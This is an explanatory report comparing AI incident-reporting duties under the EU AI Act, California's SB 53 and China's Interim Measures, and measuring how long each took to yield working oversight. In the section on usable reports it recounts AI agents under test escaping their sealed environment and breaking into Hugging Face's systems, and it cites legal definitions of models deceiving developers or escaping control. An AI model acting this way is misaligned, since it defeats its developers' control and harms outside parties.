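# How long it takes for an AI reporting law to produce working government oversight

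## What the three reporting regimes require

An AI reporting law requires companies that build AI systems to tell a government which models they have, what risks they have found and what has gone wrong. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act of 2024, California in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (usually called SB 53), and China in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of 2023. Each law sets a date from which companies must comply. The government must also hire staff, write forms and set up secure channels before officials can read the reports and act on them, and that work may finish after the compliance date.

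In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties began to bind developers on 1 January 2026. From that day, a developer that discovered a "critical safety incident", the law's term for the gravest failures of an advanced model, had 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. On 29 January, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske wrote in *Today's General Counsel* that Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system, and that its website gave contact details to use in the meantime. A company that discovered an incident on 1 January would have had to report it by 16 January, about two weeks before that article appeared. It could have sent a report to the listed contact, and the state may still have been able to receive and read it. But the statute required a reporting mechanism with set contents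 for incidents, and a confidential one for risk assessments. Cal OES has since opened a secure portal for both, which it describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

How much a gap like this matters depends on what companies must report to the government, and the three laws' requirements differ a good deal.

### The European Union

One chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding tools that can perform a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual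 measure of the computing that goes into a model) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for every provider. It must write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results. It must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only the training summary has to be public. The technical documentation stays with the provider until a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, requests it. An official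 therefore has to know that there is something to ask for. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act's upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the 10^25 threshold as under review. Once a model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at the latest. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the AI Office can learn of a model well before the public does.

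The extra duties for this tier stand in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the legal text. Providers must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. They must also keep track of serious incidents and report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". What counts as a serious incident is a question of its own, but the European Commission's *Recital 115* page makes clear that the harm may come from a model's development as well as its use. (A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation; it creates no duty by itself.)

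The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days. The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts wrote and the Commission accepts as a way to demonstrate compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure. It must submit a report on each systemic-risk model before release. It must confirm its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

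Much of the detail that would make the EU regime useful to an official is therefore in a document that companies need not sign. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. A provider that does not sign must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission by other means that it complies, but it has not committed to the two-day deadline.

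According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a formal request for information, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Article 101 has no lower maximum for refusals, although Christoph gives one of 1%. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission has had the power to fine only since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

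### California

SB 53 covers fewer companies. The law's full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, while large ones must meet all of the law's requirements.

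Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

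Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they manage these risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company would become concerned, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and its response to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

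The second public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. A small frontier developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

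SB 53 lets companies choose the form of their disclosures. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies can therefore both comply with documents that an official would struggle to compare.

The confidential reports to the state are more unusual. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, such as having them write code or run experiments in-house. A company may use a model this way for months before it releases anything, and it need not publish any document in that time. The duty has two weaknesses. The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" of its choosing by telling Cal OES in writing.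 It also has to summarize only the assessments it has made, so a company that assesses little will have little to send. The framework must cover risks from internal use, which reduces the second weakness but doesn't remove it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. Gray and Noveroske point out that the statute does not define "discover" and advise companies to settle on a meaning themselves, which gives developers some say over when the 15 days start. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn whichever authority suits the incident. That may be a police force, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most dangerous incidents.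 National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the 24-hour rule more narrowly than the statute does, as a shorter deadline for the same notice to Cal OES.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers; reviewing the public's reports is optional. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual digest of the incidents, which Cal OES must produce from 2027.

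A violation of SB 53 can bring a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the money. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, a limit that legal summaries tend to leave out. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million that hides a critical safety incident has broken the law, but this clause provides no fine for it. The fines are also small compared with the EU's. The EU maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion, which would take thousands of separate SB 53 violations to reach.

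### China

China's Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They set no compute or revenue threshold. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

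Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The CAC requires both before launch and interprets the category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. A company with its own model goes through this filing procedure, while a company whose application calls a model that another company has already filed goes through a lighter local registration, also before launch.

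Article 14 of the Measures also requires providers to report after the fact. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This trigger is very different from the mass-casualty events in SB 53. Article 21 relies on the penalties in existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes have no applicable penalty, the authorities may issue a warning or order a correction, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

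In China, companies must file before release, so a reviewer who takes three extra months over a filing delays the launch by three months. If Cal OES takes three extra months to read an incident report, the model stays in use and the company loses nothing. Requiring a filing before release also gives the government information whether or not anything goes wrong, while an incident report reaches an official only if the developer notices the event, judges that it qualifies and sends the report.

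However, a filing describes a service before launch, so it cannot include failures that happen later. The Chinese rules also do not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, which California's quarterly summaries do cover. The EU's approach falls between the two. Its notifications, and the model reports from companies that signed the Code, can arrive before release, but providers do not need the AI Office's approval to launch. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model afterwards.

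### Four kinds of information

Across the three regimes, companies produce four kinds of information. Public documents reach the most readers but are the most heavily redacted. Periodic confidential summaries can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. Incident reports are the most specific, but they come after the event. Pre-release filings come early enough for an authority to object, if it has the power to.

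| Kind of information | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Summary of training content, from every provider | Frontier AI framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Statement of the users, settings and purposes that a service suits |
| Periodic confidential summaries | None at fixed intervals; technical documentation on request | Risk from internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule (large developers) | None |
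| Incident reports | Serious incidents, "without undue delay"; two days under the Code if critical infrastructure is affected | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; 24 hours where life is at imminent risk | Illegal content, promptly after discovery |
| Pre-release filings | Notice within two weeks of meeting 10^25 operations or knowing that the model will; framework and model report from Code signatories | None to the state | Security assessment and algorithm filing before a public launch |

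## How to define and measure the delay

A company can owe a government any of these reports long before officials are able to use them. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties on general-purpose models began to apply to providers only on 2 August 2025. For that year the law was in force, although no model developer yet had to send the AI Office anything. Anyone can check the date a law enters into force, but no single date establishes that oversight works, because the authority must receive usable reports and be able to check and respond to them.

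### Eight milestones

| Milestone | What marks it | Can outsiders date it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The final adoption or signature of the law | Yes |
| Application date | A duty starts to bind developers | Yes, from the law's text |
| Guidance published | The authority explains what it expects a report to contain | Yes |
| Intake channel open | Developers can send reports through a working form, portal or mailbox | Usually |
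| Competent staff in post | People who can judge a technical report have started work | Roughly, from job notices and headcounts |
| Enforcement date | The authority may investigate, order changes or fine | Yes, from the law's text |
| First report received | A developer's report reaches the authority | Only if someone discloses it |
| First report acted on | The authority questions the developer, orders a change, warns others, or reads the report and decides that it need do nothing | Rarely |

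In practice, governments depart from this ideal order. For example, SB 53 has no separate enforcement date, so California's Attorney General could sue from the day the law took effect, before Cal OES had released its official reporting system.

"Lead time" means the time from enactment to one of the later milestones, and the figure means little unless the milestone is named. SB 53's lead time was 94 days to its application date, but it may be many times longer to the first report acted on.

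The last two milestones also depend on events outside the authority's control. If no critical safety incident happens, Cal OES will receive no incident reports from developers, even if its portal works well. The confidential summaries of internal use are a better measure, because large developers must send them on a schedule whether or not an incident has happened.

### What makes a report usable

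A report is usable only if it covers the event that matters, arrives in time, can be compared with other reports, and reaches someone who can understand and act on it. For example, a prompt and well-formatted report about the wrong event is not usable.

The first test depends mostly on the law's definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. SB 53's definition includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It can still miss a good deal. In July 2026, six months after SB 53 began to bind developers, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI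 models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a deputy director at Cal OES told a legislative hearing the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

A wider definition means more reports for someone to read. Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader duty burdens the receiving authority as well as the companies, particularly if staff review each report by hand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, treats the trade-off between the reliability of reports and the resources needed to process them as critical when a government decides who may report.

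Whether a report arrives in time depends on what the authority can still do when it arrives. A legal deadline is a rough guide to this because it usually runs from the day the company discovers the incident, and discovery can be slow. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer can therefore meet a 15-day deadline when reporting an incident that began months earlier.

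The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the "end date" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two companies could therefore report durations that differ by weeks for nearly identical failures, making their reports hard to compare.

The reader's ability matters as much as the report's contents. For incidents involving AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. SB 53 does not require a report to include any of these. The short description it does require can alert a specialist who knows what to ask for next, but a generalist may file it without following up. Sidhu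 and colleagues add that collecting incident information is not enough to learn from incidents or reduce risk, and the California working group wanted a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing decisions on them.

### Chosen delay and slippage

The delay between enactment and a working system has two parts. Chosen delay runs from enactment to the date the law sets for a step, and slippage runs from that date to the day the administration completes the step. The distinction matters because a legislature can shorten the chosen delay by setting an earlier date, but doing so may increase slippage.

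An American law on cyberattacks shows both the delay a legislature chooses and the slippage beyond it. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the law, signed on 15 March 2022, gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose a reporting rule and another 18 months from publication to finish it. Congress had therefore chosen a delay of up to three and a half years. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the agency published its proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and in July 2026 expected to finish that September. By July the rule was about nine months late and still unfinished. A shutdown of CISA's parent department that spring had delayed meetings on the rule, so the agency was not responsible for all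 of the slippage.

California's chosen delay was far shorter, at 94 days for SB 53, and it came from the state's default rule more than from a decision by the legislature. Under that rule, which appears in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after enactment. Nobody had to estimate how long Cal OES would need.

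SB 53 sets no date for opening the reporting mechanism, so the agency missed no explicit deadline. But developers had to report from 1 January, so it seems fairer to treat that date as the implied deadline. By that measure, the official system was at least four weeks late.

When legislators do set dates, they bargain over them, as they did with independent audits of AI developers. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, listed 2028 as the start date for audits. The version the legislature passed moved the date up to 2026. After the veto, a draft of SB 53 set it at 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that later amendments removed the audits. Technical readiness is unlikely to explain such large changes in about a year.

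Deliberate delay can be hard to distinguish from slippage. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in a US state, quotes an interviewee who described overwhelmed implementers and commitments paced to match available capacity. So a late date in a law or plan may be slippage that someone anticipated and wrote in. The study also found that measures to make AI use visible took effect before enforcement did, partly because the executive can create inventories and oversight teams alone but needs the legislature for public enforcement.

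### Steps in series and in parallel

How long preparation takes depends on which steps can overlap. A hypothetical authority might need 9 months to write its rules, 12 to hire its staff and 4 to build its portal. It would be ready after 25 months if it did these one after another, but after 12 if it started them all on the first day.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the portal's designers need the finished rules to know which questions to put on the form. The portal then opens in month 13, a month after hiring ends. Halving the hiring time would now save nothing. Finishing the rules two months sooner would save only one month, because hiring would still end in month 12. If the law bound developers three months after enactment, as SB 53 did, companies would be sending in reports for ten months before the authority was ready for them.

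The American cyber rule had a sequence of this kind. The 18 months for the final rule began only when CISA published its proposal, so publishing the proposal a few weeks late pushed back the final deadline too. Europe's "regulatory sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can test AI systems, involved a similar wait. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) noted, just under a year before the deadline then set for August 2026, that many member states would have to draft and adopt national legislation before they could open a sandbox. A ministry can plan staffing while parliament debates the legislation, but it can't safely open a sandbox until there is a legal basis for it.

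Adding up the delays of separate steps overstates the total delay when the steps overlapped. The total depends on the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before, and outsiders often have to infer that chain from a few public dates.

### Where the clock starts

Measuring the delay from enactment is fair when judging an administration, which can't be late in applying a law that does not exist. But this measure omits the time spent passing the law, which matters when judging whether a government responded to a technology in time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

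The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force seven weeks later. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply 12 months after entry into force, almost 14 months after adoption and 51 months after the proposal. The 51-month figure somewhat overstates the delay, because the proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

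The choice of starting point can reverse a comparison. California's law began to bind developers about three months after enactment, a much shorter delay than the EU's. But counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU was faster, taking 32 months to California's 37.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) also measures from ChatGPT's launch and counts 610 days to the AI Act's entry into force. In its simulation, passing the law a year earlier cut the total "social burden" of institutions lagging behind the technology by 64.2%, while shortening the two-year rollout to one year cut it by only 30.3%. This gap comes largely from how the model works, so it is weaker evidence for passing laws early than it seems. Passing the law a year earlier moves the midpoint of the institutional response by twelve months, while shortening the rollout by a year moves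 it by six, and the reduction in burden per month that the midpoint moves is nearly the same in both cases.

Few measurements exist of the delay between a law's proposal and its enactment. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, call this delay the "proposal-enactment gap" and found that it lasted more than a year for several US federal documents, with a maximum of 664 days. The 664-day case was a provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service, with AI as one possible research priority, so it is a weak guide to a contested safety law. The figures also cover only proposals that became law. The gap can't be measured for bills that failed, and SB 1047 is the most important AI bill of that kind.

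State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It passed both houses in under seven months. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked for one based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened the working group, which reported in June 2025, and he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 that September. The veto delayed legislation, but the state gained some evidence in that time. Almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 began to bind developers.

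The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets no separate start date for incident reports, so the duty to file them would have applied by default from 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53's. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about an incident. Audits, a supervisory board and the fines for dangerous violations would have followed in January 2026, and regulations updating the bill's compute thresholds would have been due by January 2027.

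A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a larger figure, saying that "very roughly" the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. This estimate can't be checked, because the article does not name the employee or explain how they reached the number, and "state AI policy" is not a milestone that anyone can date. Comparing the texts of the older bill and SB 53 gives a delay of one year for incident reporting. For audits, the delay has no end date, because SB 53 does not require them. No one can know whether California would have staffed the new board on time, or whether a court would have blocked the law first. Two years is a reasonable guess if it includes the time California may need to make SB 53 as strong as the older bill.

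Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The bill's text gives him a good case, because it covered events in which a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, as well as critical failures of a developer's controls. But the event also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and OpenAI's lawyers could have contested that.

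### Limits of the measurement

Three regimes are too few to give a meaningful average. Their requirements also differ, so a fast result in one may reflect an easier task. All three are laws that passed, so the sample leaves out places where proposals stalled. *Between Niti and Nyaya* found, for example, that North Carolina's House Bill 934 got through two committees in the spring of 2025, went to a third and was still there.

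Several milestones may not have been reached, and for those the elapsed time is only a minimum. In December 2026, any step California has not completed under SB 53 has a lead time of at least 14 months, and any unfinished step under the AI Act has a lead time of at least 29 months. Leaving out unfinished steps would make governments look faster than they are, because the slowest steps are the most likely to be missing.

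Confidentiality is a worse problem, because SB 53's reports are exempt from public records law and the annual digest is anonymised, so outsiders may never learn when the first report arrived. If Cal OES received and acted on a report in secret, the true lead time is shorter than the supposed minimum. For the last two milestones, a lack of public evidence therefore shows only how long outsiders have been unable to confirm that the system works. Legislators may know little more. At the August hearing on the hack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

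## From enactment to enforceable duties: start dates, codes and implementing acts

The European Union's dates are easier to establish than California's because the AI Act itself sets most of them. The Act was adopted on 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 415 days after adoption, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, 780 days after adoption. In California, the duties and the enforcement powers both began 94 days after enactment.

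According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date, but providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The lead time for older models is therefore 1,145 days from enactment, or a little over three years.

This exemption probably limits the AI Office's oversight less than its length suggests. Developers replace their best models within months, so by late 2026 they have already replaced most of the exempt ones. Some will stay in use, though, because a business that built a product on an older model may see no reason to switch, and anyone who downloaded an open-source model can keep running it indefinitely.

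### A year of duties without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, a provider that ignored its duties was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it, demand documents from it or require access to its model. Christoph notes that the AI Office could engage with providers informally before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), an answer on its AI Act help site, describes how the AI Office used that year. The office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks and how they could do better. It also built the structures and skills it would need to use its formal powers. The Commission calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue, and if anything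 intensify, now that the powers exist. The AI Office may use those powers where a dialogue is not enough.

The dialogues' results are hard to judge because the Commission did not say in its answer how many took place, which companies took part or what they changed as a result. A dialogue can produce better information than a formal demand, because engineers can explain what a document means and officials can ask follow-up questions on the spot. But officials could not check the answers unless the company agreed.

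Companies did have reasons to cooperate. They knew when the enforcement powers would begin, and few would want to have a record of refusing to cooperate by then. In its invitation to sign the Code of Practice, the European Commission (2025) also promised that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they kept to the Code. Christoph notes that the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Until August 2026, however, companies that had not signed could decline those requests without legal penalty. They therefore had the weakest incentives to cooperate, and the AI Office was likely to know less about them than about signatories.

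A second forum, the Signatory Taskforce, took longer to form. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page says that the companies that signed the Code established the taskforce, and that the AI Office chairs it to help signatories apply the Code coherently. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported its creation in mid-February 2026, more than six months after the duties began. The taskforce had met four times by 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) records that the fourth meeting covered model safety, systemic risk management and copyright.

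The taskforce could make reports easier to compare, since companies that interpret a measure the same way will tend to report the same things. It can do less about Meta, which has not signed the code, or about xAI on copyright and transparency, because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### The Code and the guidelines

The AI Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, which would have given companies three months to prepare before the duties began. The Commission received the final text of the Code on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, noted that the text came after months of negotiation and only three weeks before the duties began. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the text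 with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in the final version of the code, each with one or more points. The Commission planned to publish the list of signatories on 1 August, so a company that wanted to be on it from the start had 22 days to read the final text, check it against its own practices and get approval to sign. The largest developers had an easier task because this was the fourth version and they had been able to comment on the drafts. A smaller company that had not followed the drafting had to work through all 40 measures from scratch.

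The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began. The Act set no deadline for the guidelines, so they were not formally late. But they explain key concepts, including when a model counts as general-purpose and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Until they were published, some companies could not be confident that the duties covered them.

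The Code's delay left companies less time to prepare, because the Act's duties applied on 2 August 2025 whether or not the Code was finished. That fixed date gave everyone involved a reason to finish the Code. The experience with high-risk systems, which the Act regulates separately, was very different.

### Two implementing acts

The AI Act leaves some procedures to "implementing acts", which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a committee of national officials gives its opinion. The Commission needed two to supervise general-purpose models. One set up a panel of scientific advisers, and the other set out how to evaluate a model and conduct a case that may lead to a fine.

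The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) established the scientific panel. The Commission adopted the regulation on 7 March 2025, almost five months before the model duties began. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, if a simple majority of members agrees. With the support of a third of the panel, the member in charge of a task can also ask the AI Office to demand information from a provider. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

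The rules were ready early, but appointing the experts took another 15 months. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026. The selection rules may explain part of that delay. The Commission had to look for at least one suitable national, and no more than three, from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It also had to seek gender balance and exclude anyone whose ties to AI providers could affect their independence, which rules out many of the people who know the most advanced models best.

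The late appointments did less damage than the 15 months suggest. The panel's power to send alerts only took effect on 2 August 2026, two months after the experts were in place. But the AI Office went ten months without the panel's advice on questions such as how to evaluate a model, while providers were already submitting information. The panel also had little time to organise itself. On 3 August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel had only "recently" met for the first time.

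The procedural act came much later. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that the Commission was still drafting it and that national officials would discuss it on 15 December. The Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and published it the next day. Under its final article, the regulation entered into force on the twentieth day after publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives that date as 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers began.

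Those eight days made almost no practical difference. The regulation covers evaluations and fines, so the AI Office could have sent a simple request for documents on 2 August without it. Still, the Commission took 767 days from the Act's adoption to settle how it would use its strongest powers, and it finished less than two weeks before those powers began.

The regulation was worth having because it spells out what access to a model the Commission can demand. Each decision demanding access must specify the technical means and the time limit. The access may cover the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to the company's own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. According to the law firm CMS, the draft already included access to weights and hosting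 infrastructure, and the Commission kept both in the final text.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that points to a breach on first examination. For a dangerous model, this power matters more than the power to fine, because a fine comes at the end of a long procedure.

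Under that procedure, the provider must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. So even if the Commission had sent its findings on the regulation's first day, it could not have imposed a fine before September 2026. A real case will take much longer. Christoph uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023 and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If AI Act cases follow the same pattern, the first fine on a model provider would come no earlier than August 2027, more than three years after the Act's adoption.

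The regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. A provider that failed to write its technical documentation in 2025 and still had none in August 2026, when the Commission's powers began, could therefore be fined. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules in 2025 but put things right before the powers began. The five years have not run out, but a court might object to a fine that the Commission had no power to impose at the time of the breach, and the regulation does not settle the point.

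The dates for the supporting documents and bodies compare as follows.

| Step | When it was due | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the scientific panel | No date set | Adopted 7 March 2025 |
| Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | No date set; duties began 2 August 2025 | 18 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on classifying high-risk systems | 2 February 2026 | Still a draft in June 2026 |
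| Appointment of the scientific panel | No date set; alerts possible from 2 August 2026 | Announced 1 June 2026 |
| Procedure for evaluations and fines | No date set; powers began 2 August 2026 | Adopted 20 July 2026, in force 10 August 2026 |

### What the Omnibus postponed and what it left alone

By the summer of 2026, the Commission had completed every step in the table except the one on high-risk systems. These are AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and border control, or in products that already need safety approval. The Act's requirements for them were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for the products. The requirements depended on technical standards that European standards bodies had to write, and on authorities that each member state had to designate. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the Act's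 overall enforcement a hybrid model, shared between member states and the Commission.

Both kinds of preparation ran late. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amending the Act, citing delays in designating authorities and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. Simmons & Simmons reported that the Commission had missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reported that, in the weeks before August 2026, the Commission was still consulting on a draft of that guidance, and a committee of the Polish parliament had only just adopted a draft bill to create Poland's oversight body.

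The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules begin to apply once standards or other support tools were available. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead sets fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, delays of 16 and 12 months. It also requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. In the same package, legislators gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open the regulatory sandboxes that many had struggled to prepare.

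According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, published it on 24 July and brought it into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun. The EU had taken more than three years to pass the AI Act, but it took less than eight months to postpone part of it. The Omnibus had a much narrower subject, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone to agree.

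The EU can also set a short lead time. The same law, the Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, 147 days after signature. Companies can understand the core of the ban without a European standard, although the law still has to define which safeguards are adequate.

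Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) states that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models, and Wilson Sonsini confirms that the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Keeping these dates makes sense because the Commission had a finished Code and a single supervisor for these models, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. The high-risk rules required more preparatory steps, and a delay in any of them could leave companies without a standard to follow or an authority to ask.

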